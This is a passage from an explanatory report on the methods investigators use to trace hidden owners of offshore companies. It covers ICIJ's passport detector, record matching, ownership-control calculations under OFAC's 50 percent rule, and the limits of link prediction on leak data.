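Offshore agents ask their clients for copies of their passports, so a leak from an agent is likely to contain thousands. Each passport gives a full name, nationality and date of birth, which makes it much easier to tell apart people who share a name. For years ICIJ's reporters looked for passports by searching for phrases such as "place of birth" or file names such as "passport.pdf". They missed many. Neither search would find a passport saved as "scan_0047.pdf" if OCR had garbled its text. The phrases also appear in many documents that are not passports, and going through the results often took weeks.

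ICIJ's *How we use machine learning to find passports* (2025) describes a detector that ICIJ built with researchers at OsloMet University and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. The detector works from images of pages, so it does not depend on a file's text or name. The software converts every file into images, then searches each one for a passport using YOLO, a model that other researchers had trained to locate everyday objects in photographs. The Norwegian team spent months labelling ICIJ documents and retraining YOLO to recognise passports. When YOLO finds one, a separate OCR program reads the two lines of standardised, machine-readable text at the bottom of the photo page, which give the holder's name, date of birth, passport number and country.

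On a machine with one mid-sized graphics processor, the detector processes up to 500 pages a minute, or a million pages in about 33 hours. ICIJ estimates that it has 100 per cent recall and 86 per cent precision, which suits journalists who check every flagged image by hand.

Both figures come from a test collection and may not hold for a new leak. ICIJ does not give the number of passports in the test. If there were 300 and the detector found every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Precision is more likely to fall, because passports are probably rarer in a real leak than in a test collection, so the software has more ordinary pages to mistake for passports.

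ICIJ gives one example, from an investigation still under way in 2025 into a leak of more than 110,000 documents. Staff used Datashare to select the 75,000 documents that contained images, and the detector flagged about 1,000 images as passports. Journalists checked each of these three times. After they removed duplicates and pages without a country, about 500 different passports were left. ICIJ does not say how many of the discarded images were false alarms and how many were duplicates, so the detector's precision is known only to be at least about 50 per cent.

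Even so, this saves a lot of time. At a minute per review, the checking would take one person 50 hours, and the journalists got a list of people sorted by country that they could send to reporters who knew the local names. But the list only identifies people whose passports were in the files. Agents keep copies for directors and shareholders as well as owners, so somebody has to open the folder to find out whether Marta owns Larch or only signs on its behalf.

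ICIJ has published the code that runs the detector but keeps the trained model for its staff, members and partners. It fears an attacker could use the model to work out which passports were in the training data. Other newsrooms would have to train their own model.

### Owners the files did not name

ICIJ and Quartz did not report, for any of these investigations, that a model had identified an owner whom the files did not name. The closest case is the Luanda Leaks, where the program led reporters to board papers they would not have found by keyword search, but the papers themselves showed which companies were involved. In each case, the link was already written in documents that a source had taken a risk to copy.

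Sometimes nobody had written down the owner's name. Two months after Mossack Fonseca learned of the breach, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75 per cent of its 10,500 in Panama, according to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers leak reveals Mossack Fonseca's chaotic scramble*. Together that is about 28,000 companies. Better software might find a few of the owners, who may have left traces in emails that the firm never followed up, but for the others there was probably nothing to find. When a reporter from Süddeutsche Zeitung reached Leticia Montoya, the nominee director of thousands of these companies, she said she did not know who owned them and told him to ask Mossack Fonseca.

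In 2018, reporters published a second leak of 1.2 million Mossack Fonseca files. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Fresh Financial Secrets* (2018) says the leak revealed new financial details about the footballer Lionel Messi and the family of Argentina's president. Reporters had already spent more than a year on the first set of files, but these details came from the new ones.

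It is harder to know how many leads reporters missed in files they did have. Newer tools are meant to show them names they would not think to search for. OpenAleph's *Behind the Update* (2025) describes a feature in a search program for investigators that lists the most frequent names in a set of documents and the names that tend to appear beside them. This could help a reporter who has no particular person in mind, although the most frequent name in an agent's files may well be the agent's own. ICIJ has similarly said that its own software is useful only if it extracts the right names and those names matter to the investigation.

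The software company Galois tried to train a model to pick out the names worth investigating from the published Panama and Paradise data. Its examples of interesting people were those who also appeared in Wikipedia and similar databases. Most of them had few connections in the network, but so did most people in the data, so the number of connections did little to identify them. A model trained this way would also tend to favour people who were already famous, whom reporters can find by searching the data for a list of names.

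Some leads were missed for reasons unrelated to software. ICIJ's director told the NZ Herald that when the Panama stories came out, American officials came to his door and demanded the files. A few weeks later, he learned that the whistleblower had already given them to the tax authorities in the United States, Britain and Australia, but the Americans had not looked at them.

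## How are scattered records joined into a chain of ownership?

Suppose that Larch's shares belong to two other companies instead of a trust. The land register in London names Larch, a file in the British Virgin Islands names the two shareholders, and a register in Cyprus lists someone called Marta as a part-owner of one of them. An outsider has to decide whether the two Larches are the same company and whether the Marta in Cyprus is the right Marta. This matching is called entity resolution, and it usually involves cleaning the names, choosing which records to compare, scoring each pair and setting the score above which a pair counts as a match. Only then can the outsider calculate whether Marta's stakes give her control of Larch.

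### Cleaning the names

A computer treats "Larch Ltd." and "LARCH LTD" as different strings of characters, so programs first remove such differences. The search tool OpenAleph puts names in lower case and strips punctuation and accents, which turns "John Smith & Associates Ltd." into "john smith associates ltd".

Words such as Holding and Corporation are harder to deal with because so many unrelated companies share them. OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and lists of politicians into one open database, gives the example of Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation in *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025). A standard measure, based on how many letters must be changed to turn one name into the other, rates them 89 per cent alike. OpenSanctions' program treats "Business" and "Corporation" as generic, compares only Sparkles with Sporks, and gets 50 per cent. It also classes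 both a Russian OAO and a German Aktiengesellschaft as joint stock companies. Deleting the legal form would lose useful evidence, since Larch Ltd and Larch SA may well be separate companies in one group.

Names of people vary even more. OpenSanctions lists 13 spellings of Abd al-Karim in the Latin alphabet alone, and others in Arabic, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Chinese and other scripts. Converting all names to Latin letters would make them comparable, but it would also create false similarities. Several different Chinese surnames, for example, all become "Li". OpenSanctions therefore converts names only from languages where the result is reliable. For the rest, it uses a dictionary of 1.16 million spellings of given and family names, taken from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia.

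### Choosing which pairs to compare

Checking 1,000 names against a register of a million people means a billion comparisons. One language model tested in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) needed about 70 seconds per pair, so a billion pairs would take it more than 2,000 years. Even with much faster programs, it makes sense to compare only records that already have something in common, which programmers call blocking.

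OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) describes what is essentially a small search engine that lists the records containing each phone number, tax number or fragment of a name. The names Petersen and Pettersen share the fragments "pet", "ter", "ers", "rse" and "sen", so the program would compare them despite the different spelling.

However, a program can never match a pair that blocking has left out. This matters most when an outsider is looking for a company's parent, because the two names may not look alike. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a public set of test cases for linking companies in the same corporate family, sorts those cases by how much the names reveal the connection. The name Larch gives no clue to Marta's other companies, so an outsider needs a record of the shareholding.

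### Scoring a pair

Many programs score pairs with a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), they were formalising earlier work by the geneticist Howard Newcombe and his colleagues. For each field, such as surname or date of birth, the method needs two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people mistype names, marry and move house.
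- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures how often the field agrees by coincidence.

A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the score. Each extra point, or bit, doubles the odds that the two records match. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

The score also has to reflect how likely a match was before anyone looked at the fields. Suppose that an outsider checks 1,000 names against a million records, and that there is only one true match among the billion pairs. The odds that a pair chosen at random is the true match are about one to a billion, and log2 of those odds is −29.9. The scoring starts there. The other values in this example are invented too:

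| Field that agrees | m | u | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| Given name | 0.9 | 0.01 | 6.5 |
| Birth month and year | 0.98 | 1/900 | 9.8 |
| Country of residence | 0.9 | 0.02 | 5.5 |

Agreement on surname, given name, and birth month and year adds 26.2 bits, for a total of −3.7. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free matching program, gives the formula for turning a total M into a probability, 2^M / (1 + 2^M), which here is only about 7 per cent. The probability is low because, among a billion pairs, about 11 pairs of different people are expected to agree on all three fields by chance (a billion × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1/900), and there is only one real match. If the country of residence also agrees, the expected number of coincidences falls to about 0.2, and the probability rises to about 77 per cent.

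The example also shows why it helps to clean the names first. If the program treats Iain in one record and Ian in the other as different names, the given name subtracts 3.3 bits instead of adding 6.5. The probability then drops from 77 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, even though the other three fields agree.

Adding up the bits assumes that the fields are independent, as Splink's guide explains, but people with the same surname often live in the same country. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who share Marta's name and birth month also live in her country. The right u for country is then 0.3, the field adds only 1.6 bits, and the match probability is about 18 per cent instead of 77.

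Using a single value of u for all surnames is also misleading. If Marta's surname were ten times as common as the average in the table, the same four agreements would give a match probability of about 25 per cent. Bingham found that names shared by more than ten people almost always have a coincidental match in ICIJ's leak database.

Outsiders who search by hand face the same problem. EBU's *Financial OSINT*, a guide for reporters, says that ten companies with the same registered address probably have a common relationship. That is reasonable if the address is a private house. If it belongs to a formation agent with thousands of clients, u is high and the shared address is very weak evidence of a link. For the same reason, a shared director is weak evidence if she is a professional nominee like Leticia Montoya.

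People who deliberately hide their ownership cause a different error. Programs estimate m, the probability that a detail agrees across two records of the same person, from ordinary records, where it is usually high. Someone who gives each agent a different spelling or birth date will have a much lower m, so the program will be too confident that two of her records belong to different people.

### Setting the threshold

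Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The program accepts pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person checks those in between. Users decide beforehand what rates of wrong links and missed links they can tolerate. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that, for any given error rates, this rule leaves the fewest possible cases for a person to check. Some users skip this check, including Britain's Ministry of Justice, which uses Splink to link records from prisons, probation and courts. Its *Splink Master Record* says that any pair above a set probability counts as the same person.

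An outsider who plans to name someone in public would want a high threshold. A probability of 99 per cent requires a total score of about 6.6 bits, and the four fields in the example reach only 1.8. The day of birth would add almost 5 bits, just enough to reach the threshold. Passports in leaked files show the day, but the EU's registers give outsiders only the month and year.

Companies are easier to match when both records include an official number, because two companies in the same register should never share one. OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms* gives a shared Russian registration number a weight of 0.95, close to the 1.00 for a name. Outsiders often lack this number, because a foreign land register or a scanned contract may give only the company's name.

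### How accurate the programs are

Ordinary variations in a company's name are fairly easy to handle. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) tested name-matching programs on Portuguese company names with abbreviations, missing punctuation and misspellings. Simple measures of how similar two strings are, some of them decades old, were more than 92 per cent accurate.

Joining records across a whole national register is harder. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) grouped more than a million company entries from Swiss records by name, then checked the result against official company numbers. The method was meant to be cautious, but its precision was 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of the pairs it matched were entries for different companies. Its recall was 42 per cent, so it missed more than half of the true matches, because many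 companies had appeared under more than one name.

Smith and colleagues built their test from sanctions data. OpenSanctions' analysts had spent years deciding whether records from 293 sources referred to the same person, company or ship, which gave 755,540 labelled pairs. The study used F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. OpenSanctions' rule-based program scored 91.3 per cent, and the language model GPT-4o scored 99.0. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model, scored 98.2. People can run it on their own machines, so it could suit a newsroom that cannot send a leak to an outside company.

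The F1 scores overstate how well the programs would do in a real search. About 77 per cent of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have had an F1 score of 87 per cent. A third of the pairs were matches that followed automatically from others. For example, merging two records of a politician also merges the two records of the office he held.

For outsiders, the pairs that analysts had judged to be different are a better guide to the risk of a false merge. The study's figures imply that the rule-based program wrongly accepted about 62 per cent of these pairs, and GPT-4o about 4 per cent. OpenSanctions had deliberately set a low threshold for the rule-based program because its analysts check the results. The program gave a score of 0.98 out of 1, for example, to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they had different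 fathers and national ID numbers.

Even a 4 per cent error rate can produce mostly false matches when real matches are rare. Suppose that blocking leaves an outsider with 5,000 candidate pairs, of which 50 are real matches. A program with GPT-4o's error rates would accept nearly all of the 50 and about 190 of the others, so only about one in five accepted pairs would be correct.

Most of the language models' errors in the study involved names in different scripts or small errors in the records, such as a date one day out, which the models treated as proof that two people were different. The study did not test records that someone had falsified to avoid a match. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) says that OpenSanctions now uses two models to judge doubtful pairs, with one instructed to look for reasons to reject the match, and that a person decides if their answers differ.

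After judging the pairs, a program has to sort all the records into groups, one for each person or company. If record 1 matches record 2, and record 2 matches record 3, the simplest method puts all three together, so a single false match can merge two large groups. *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026) tested this step on 3,633 names of 2,880 organisations from ten countries and territories, including China, Japan and Thailand. The models became better at finding possible matches, but the final groups improved only a little.

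### From shares to control

Once matching has shown that the company A that owns part of C is the same A in which Marta holds shares, an investigator can calculate her stake in C. Suppose Marta holds 60 per cent of both A and B, while A holds 40 per cent of C and B holds 20 per cent. The EU's ownership test multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results, which gives her 36 per cent of C (24 + 12). This is her economic share, roughly the part of C's profits that would reach her if every company paid out all it earned.

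Her share of the votes is larger. Because she can win any ordinary vote in A, she decides how A uses all of its 40 per cent in C. *De Facto Control* (2017) therefore argues that lawyers should not multiply percentages to work out who controls a company. Marta either controls A or does not, and if she does, all of A's votes in C are hers. The same applies to B's 20 per cent, so she controls 60 per cent of the votes in C.

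Under the usual definition, given in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a person controls a company if she and the companies she controls together hold more than 50 per cent of it. Because this definition refers to itself, company control has become a well-known test problem in computer science, according to *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020). A program can start with Marta and add A and B, because she has a majority in each. It then totals the votes that Marta, A and B hold in every other company, finds 60 per cent for C, and adds C. It repeats the count until a round adds no new company.

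One round is often not enough, because each newly controlled company adds its own shareholdings. If C holds 30 per cent of a fourth company, D, and A holds 25 per cent, Marta controls D with 55 per cent of the votes, although her economic share is only about 26 per cent. The gap between control and economic share grows as chains get longer. Someone who holds 51 per cent of a company that holds 51 per cent of a second, which holds 51 per cent of a third, controls all three but has an economic share of only about 13 per cent in the third.

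Errors in matching carry over into this calculation. If C's shareholder list has B under an old name and the program fails to connect the two, it counts only A's 40 per cent, and Marta appears to control neither C nor D. Confusing two similar names can be just as damaging. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (Nishat, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a European central bank, with the names changed. BetaCorp controlled AlphaCorp, which controlled a subsidiary called Beta Corp Spa, and all three held shares in the same bank. A language model trained on the central bank's ownership data mistook BetaCorp for Beta Corp Spa and named AlphaCorp as the bank's ultimate controller.

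The calculation also misses control without a majority of shares. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) points out that shareholders can form coalitions, and that a large minority stake gives more power if the other shares are widely scattered. A holder of 30 per cent may win most votes if nobody else has more than 1 per cent and few of the others vote. The calculation can also miss shares held through nominees. In the IMF's example, Mr Q's companies hold 40 per cent of Company A between them, so under the rule he does not control it. An outsider can add his daughter's 20 per cent, bringing his total to 60, only by knowing that she holds it on his behalf.

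Exact percentages are often missing too. Britain's ownership register gives stakes in bands, such as 25 to 50 per cent. If A's 40 per cent of C appeared only as a band, adding B's 20 per cent would give a total between 45 and 70 per cent, and nobody could tell whether Marta had a majority. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) describes a family business in which one person had 50 to 75 per cent and another had 25 to 50 per cent. Under the majority rule, the second person has no control.

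### The 50 percent rule

Under American sanctions, this kind of calculation determines whose property people must freeze. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists sanctioned, or "blocked", people and companies. Its 50 percent rule extends the freeze to any unlisted entity in which blocked persons, alone or together, own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. OFAC (2014) counts an indirect stake only if it runs through an entity that blocked persons themselves own 50 per cent or more.

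If OFAC sanctioned Marta, the rule would cover A and B, since she owns 60 per cent of each. Their stakes in C would then count in full, and because these total 60 per cent, the rule would cover C as well. Her 36 per cent economic share of C does not affect the result.

If she instead holds 49 per cent of A and 49 per cent of B, the rule covers neither company. Their stakes in C then don't count, so the rule doesn't cover C either. Marta would still have an economic share of 29 per cent in C, and she might well run all three companies. Selling 11 per cent of A and 11 per cent of B would have taken all three outside the rule. If a second blocked person bought 1 per cent of A and 1 per cent of B, however, the rule would cover all three again, because it adds together the stakes of different blocked persons.

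The US Commerce Department issued a rule in September 2025 that extends its export restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company meets a 50 per cent ownership test. OpenSanctions' *Down the ownership chain* (2026) gives the example of Yakhonty Kursk, a Russian company that is not on any sanctions list. One of its major shareholders is a hotel management company half-owned by Eugeny Giner, the president of the football club CSKA Moscow. Ukraine sanctioned Giner in 2022. OpenSanctions now marks every company in such a chain and lets users apply their own threshold, because reliable ownership figures are rare in most of the relevant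 countries.

Sanctioned people can also give their shares away on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his four young children. Adding up ownership percentages would have put his stake at zero, but OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped the foundations' money from moving through American banks.

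The guidance lists warning signs, including transfers to relatives, prices well below market value, new owners with no relevant experience, and transfers close to the date of the sanctions. The law firm Davis Polk thinks this weakens the clear distinction between ownership and control that the 50 percent rule used to provide. EU sanctions already take both into account, according to the EU Sanctions Helpdesk's *Why is ownership and control important?* Outsiders can check the date of a transfer in a register that lists past owners, and can sometimes find the family relationship in public records, but the price is usually in a private contract.

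## Can a model infer an owner whom the records do not link?

Suppose an outsider has matched every record correctly and still finds nothing that links Larch to Marta. Link prediction, which estimates unrecorded links from known ones, might point to a connection. Social networks use it to suggest friends, and shops use it to suggest products. ICIJ's public database seems a good place to try it. The database links 814,344 offshore entities to 771,315 officers (shareholders, directors, owners and others with a role in them), 402,246 addresses and 25,629 intermediaries.

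Bingham tested this in September 2026, with mostly negative results. He proved that a method that uses only the network cannot do better than a coin toss on about a fifth of the ownership links in the database. On most of the others, the methods he tried did only somewhat better.

### Scoring a missing link

The simplest method counts the neighbours that two points in a network share. If Marta and Larch both link to the same address, that address is a shared neighbour. As in matching records, an agent's busy office is weaker evidence than a house, so many methods give less weight to neighbours with many links. The Adamic-Adar score gives a neighbour with k links a weight of 1/log k, and the resource allocation score gives it a weight of 1/k. A house with 3 links gets about nine times the weight of an office with 30,000 under Adamic-Adar, and 10,000 times the weight under resource allocation.

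In *Why Weighting Matters*, Shi and Meyer (2026) worked out the best weight for a shared neighbour in a mathematical model where points have positions in a curved space and two points are linked if they are close enough. A point with very many links has them in every direction, so two points that share it may still be far apart. For such neighbours, the best weight is close to 1/k, where k is the neighbour's number of links.

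Graph neural networks instead learn from examples how to score a pair. Each point starts with a few numbers that describe it, such as its type and how many links it has, and the program repeatedly mixes in its neighbours' numbers. After two rounds, Larch's numbers reflect everything within two links of it. A final step combines Marta's and Larch's numbers into a score for the pair.

Researchers test a method by hiding known links and checking whether it scores them above false ones. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a company's true owner gets a higher score than a decoy, counting a tie as half. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

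A model with a high AUC can be useless in a real search. *Evaluating link prediction* (I, Mathi and Sett, 2025) warns that AUC can overstate performance because real links are rare among all possible pairs. If only one officer in a thousand scored higher than Marta as the possible owner of Larch, the AUC would be 0.999, but about 770 names would still rank above hers.

### Three people without links

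Suppose Larch's public record consists of an address, an agent and a nominee director. The network also contains Marta, Anna and Piotr, who have no links, and one of them owns Larch. A method that uses only the network has access to the type of each point and the links between points, but not to names.

If the method gives Marta a score of 0.8 as Larch's owner, it must give Anna 0.8 too. The method ignores names, so if the labels "Marta" and "Anna" were swapped, Anna would get Marta's score. But neither woman has any links, so the swap leaves the network unchanged, and Anna's score must have been 0.8 already. The same argument applies to Piotr. All three tie, so the method can only guess. It has a one-in-three chance of picking the right person, and its AUC against a single decoy is exactly 0.5.

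Bingham's proof generalizes this argument. It holds regardless of how owners behave, how the network formed, or how large the model is. More computing power does not help because the network contains no information about which of the three owns Larch.

A programmer could break the tie by giving each point a serial number or random numbers as a feature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Labeling Trick*, point out that this lets a graph neural network tell identical points apart, but the model then generalises much less well to new cases. The model might choose Piotr because he is number 3, though his number has nothing to do with who owns Larch.

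The argument also applies to some people who have links. Suppose Marta and Anna are the only two shareholders of another company, Birch Ltd, which uses the same agent as Larch. Both have a path to Larch through Birch and the agent, so a method can rank them above Piotr. It still cannot tell them apart, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. If Birch had 100 such shareholders, the chance of ranking Marta alone in first place would be at most 1 in 100.

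These structural twins have to be interchangeable in relation to Larch. If Marta owns shares in Birch and Anna owns shares in an identical company with a different agent, their surroundings might look the same, but only Marta has a path to Larch. Zhang and colleagues show that a common design of graph neural network misses this difference, because it computes the numbers for each person and company separately before combining them. Marking the person and company whose link is being predicted before the computation starts fixes the problem. No fix of this kind can work for Marta, Anna and Piotr in the first example.

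### What Bingham measured

Bingham removed all 84,172 links that the database labels as beneficial ownership and tested whether he could infer the owners from the remaining links. For each company, he compared the true owner with a decoy owner who had a similar number of other links. His basic method scored how closely both candidates were connected to the company, using Adamic-Adar with some credit for longer paths.

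| Owner's other links | Ownership links tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 32,614 | 0.559 |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 0.665 |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 0.748 |
| 8–15 | 881 | 0.781 |
| 16–40 | 239 | 0.764 |
| 41 or more | 176 | 0.955 |

The result in the first row follows from the proof, and those 17,303 links make up 20.6 per cent of the total. A method that gave the right answer 12 per cent of the time and guessed at random otherwise would get an AUC of 0.559. The high score in the last row covers only 0.2 per cent of the links. Some of those owners may be trustees or companies rather than people, since few individuals would appear 41 times in an agent's files. About 94 per cent of the ownership links are in the first three rows, and the average score for the whole table is about 0.60.

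Most of the owners are not isolated, but the average is low because in 76.2 per cent of cases no path of any length connects the owner to the company. A method that scores only paths can at best tie in those cases, so even if it got all the others right, its AUC would be about 0.62.

The paper is inconsistent about how many owners are isolated. The heading of its first figure puts the share at four in five, and its conclusion describes isolated owners as dominating the data, but its measurements contradict both. About one in five of the ownership links belongs to an owner with no other links, while about three in four join an owner and a company with no other path between them. A model is certain to do no better than chance only for the isolated owners. An owner in a part of the network separate from the company may still have distinctive surroundings that a model could use.

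Bingham's graph neural network may have learned that certain kinds of owner tend to go with certain kinds of company, even where no path joins them. For owners with one other link, its AUC was 0.670, compared with 0.559 for the basic method. For isolated owners, its AUC was exactly 0.500, which is no better than chance. Bingham also tried scoring the whole neighbourhood around each pair, but this improved on the basic method by at most about 0.02. He left a full neural network that does this to future work, and it could do somewhat better for owners who have links.

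He also tested whether structural twins matter as much as the proof implies. Finding exact twins in a network of two million points takes too much computing, so he used a standard approximation that sorts points into groups by their type, then by their neighbours' types, then by the types of their neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The AUC was 0.795 for owners who were alone in their group and 0.519 for those who shared a group with a thousand or more others. Group size predicted the result better than the number of links did.

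### The Pandora Papers

The Pandora Papers supplied 37,123 of the ownership links, 44 per cent of the total and more than any other leak. AUC rose to nearly 0.99 for the best-connected owners in the Paradise and Panama Papers, but stayed at 0.500 in the Pandora Papers, even for owners with 16 to 40 other links.

Those links typically connected Pandora owners to addresses and intermediaries that served other companies, not the one they owned. However many links they had, at most 14 per cent of Pandora owners could reach their company in three steps, compared with 99 per cent of the best-connected owners in the Paradise Papers.

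Bingham suggests that providers record ownership in different ways. ICIJ's methods may also have contributed, because the data on many Pandora owners came from spreadsheets and standard forms, which would name an owner and a company but might leave out the connected directors, agents and addresses. If so, some owners look cut off because of how ICIJ and the providers compiled the data, not because anyone took special care to hide them.

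### How a test can make guessing look like detection

Some common ways of testing can make the same kind of model appear to find nearly every hidden owner. Bingham describes five mistakes he came across in his own work. Four come from comparing the true owner with poorly chosen alternatives.

AUC rises from 0.577 to 0.985 when the decoys are people who share the company's address. The hidden owner usually has a different address, so the model learns to choose whoever is not at the company's address. In a real search, that rule would pick out almost everyone, because nearly all of the 771,315 officers are at some other address.

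Choosing decoys who have links to the company causes the same problem and gives an AUC of 0.989. The model learns that the person without a link is the owner. This is true in the test only because the researcher removed the owners' ownership links but kept the decoys' links to the company.

Another mistake is to keep the owner fixed and ask which of two companies they own. Some kinds of company are more likely than others to have a recorded owner, and the model learns to recognise them. This produces an AUC of 0.765 even for isolated owners, for whom the true figure is 0.5. Drawing decoys from all officers, including directors and secretaries, also inflates the AUC, because the model learns what owners in general look like. For owners with one other link, the AUC rises from 0.670 to 0.876, although the model is no better at telling who owns Larch.

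The last mistake is to merge records because they share a name. About a quarter of the owners that Bingham's program seemed to recover this way were coincidental matches.

To avoid these errors, he recommends removing every ownership link before computing anything, keeping the company fixed, and drawing decoys from other owners with a similar position in the network. Researchers often use a much easier test. According to *Evaluating link prediction*, they usually delete some links at random and use random unlinked pairs as decoys. These decoys tend to be further apart in the network than the pairs whose links were deleted, so a method can score well just by measuring distance. Deliberately hidden links are also unlikely to resemble links deleted at random.

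An outsider offered a tool said to find hidden owners with 98 per cent accuracy should therefore ask what the decoys were. Bingham warns that such claims are easy to produce, and the harm falls on the people the tool names.

### Names, documents and other sources

The proof applies only to the pattern of links. A name, a nationality or a sentence in an email could still make one of Marta, Anna and Piotr a more likely owner than the others. Suppose Larch's nominee director has the same rare surname as Marta's husband. A person reading the file would probably notice, but a method that ignores names could not.

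Bingham tried some of this information and found that it added little. Linking an owner to another record with the same name recovered about 7 per cent of cases, and some of those were false merges. When he counted only names shared by at most three people in the database, matching records across the leaks helped in no more than 0.7 per cent of cases. Of the isolated owners, 94.6 per cent had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data, so there was no second record to match.

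He compared the owners' names with outside data, the US sanctions list of about 20,000 names. Only 0.04 per cent of the owners matched, or roughly 30 people. He also argues that public ownership registers are of little use because they cover countries that require disclosure, not the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and the other places where most of these companies are.

This is fairly weak evidence against outside data in general. Most owners of offshore companies are not under sanctions, so even a good method would find few matches, and a sanctions list seldom shows which offshore company a person owns. Bingham did not test land records, court files, company accounts or news archives, which reporters routinely use. A name that is unique in the leak may be easier to trace in those sources than a common one. He also did not consider legitimate-interest access in the British Virgin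 Islands.

The network leaves out much of the evidence that reporters rely on. ICIJ's *Offshore Leaks Database FAQs* (2013) explains that the public data is a small portion of what ICIJ received and excludes emails, memos, corporate documents and tax filings. The network can show a company's address, but not that the address is a royal palace, the clue that led Kehoe's team to the king. For some politicians, ICIJ typed in the records by hand and published only the information connected to the politician, leaving out other people associated with the company, so those politicians have fewer links in the public database than in the files.

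A program that reads documents can add links to the network before anyone tries to predict the missing ones. The system in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* uses a language model to find people and companies mentioned in Swiss register notices, then adds them as "weak" points, separate from the verified company records. This can give a person like Marta a first link, but only if a document mentions her.

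Other gaps in the data make the problem harder than it appears from Bingham's results. Link prediction can choose only among people in the network, so it cannot score an owner whose name the agent never learned. ICIJ also removes points without links before it publishes the database. The test covers only links that an agent wrote down and ICIJ extracted, which are probably easier to predict.

Wójcik (2024), in *An Analysis of Novel Money Laundering Data Using Heterogeneous Graph Isomorphism Networks*, trains a graph neural network to predict beneficiaries in the FinCEN Files, a leak of banks' reports on suspicious payments. In payment data, the beneficiary is whoever receives the money, which may be a shell company or a bank, so predicting where a payment went does not reveal who owns the recipient.

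### Ranking suspects instead of owners

Earlier researchers had used the same leaks for an easier task. In *Inferring Bad Entities Through the Panama Papers Network*, Joaristi, Serra and Spezzano (2018) ranked the people and companies in the Panama Papers by how suspicious their connections were, without trying to find out who owned what. They used international blacklists as examples of known offenders.

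In *Validating Bad Entity Ranking in the Panama Papers via Open-source Intelligence*, Winiecki, Kappelman and colleagues found about 576 names, out of some 708,000 people and companies, that appeared on a blacklist in exactly the same spelling. The ranking gives each of the 576 a higher starting score than everyone else, and each passes part of its score along its links. The program then reverses all the links and repeats the process, so that suspicion can travel from a company to its director as well as from the director to the company.

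To test the method, the researchers hid a tenth of the blacklisted names at a time and checked how high it ranked them. Its AUC was 0.85, against 0.82 for PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. The AUC was 0.68 when the process started with the links pointing the other way.

This is consistent with Bingham's result, because a person can rank high only through links to suspicious people, and isolated owners have none. The test also measures how well the program finds people who are already on blacklists. *Identifying Malicious Users in the Offshore Leaks Networks*, a later attempt at the same task, notes that the illicit people and companies in such data are not always known. The blacklist labels are also imperfect because they depend on exact spelling.

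Winiecki and colleagues therefore checked some of the high-ranking names by hand. They found emails about registering a tugboat in Nigeria, which led them to people and companies involved in illegal fuel shipments to Syria in 2011. It helped to search for the junior staff who handled the paperwork, because they seemed less careful than their bosses to cover their tracks. The checks found independent support for the high ranking of four unlisted names. The ranking had also placed a former Mossack Fonseca lawyer, whom US prosecutors indicted in 2018, at number 3,976, within the top 0.6 per cent.

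These examples are encouraging, but the team started with names near the top of the list and did not check a comparable sample from further down. With enough searching, they might have found suspicious connections there too. They acknowledge that checking the whole ranking would have taken too much time and labour.

Comparing the leaks directly with lists of sanctioned people and politicians is simpler and does not need a ranking. OpenSanctions' *Using graph analytics to find evidence of corruption* (2022) describes a demonstration that joined its data to ICIJ's database using names alone. OpenSanctions now keeps the leak records with a relevant connection to someone on its lists. This comparison can show that a politician's name appears in the leaks, but it cannot identify a company's owner when the leaks do not record one.

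Any method that spreads suspicion through a network also has to deal with hubs, the points with very many links. *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) examined a network of 11.4 million companies and found that 92.4 per cent of those with no known record of misconduct were within three links of a company that had one. Excluding paths through hubs reduced the share to 26.4 per cent. If Larch is three links from a sanctioned company through an agent that serves thousands of clients, that is little reason to suspect Marta. Bingham suggests that researchers study the hubs themselves, because the agents, nominees and mass-registration addresses that hide owners necessarily have links.

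## Are the firms that do the hiding easier to find?

A large agent can be easy to find even when its clients are not, because each new client adds another record with the same details. Marta owns one offshore company and may appear in the records once or not at all. The agent that set up Larch has thousands of clients, and it saves money by giving their companies the same office address and the same few directors, as Mossack Fonseca did with Leticia Montoya.

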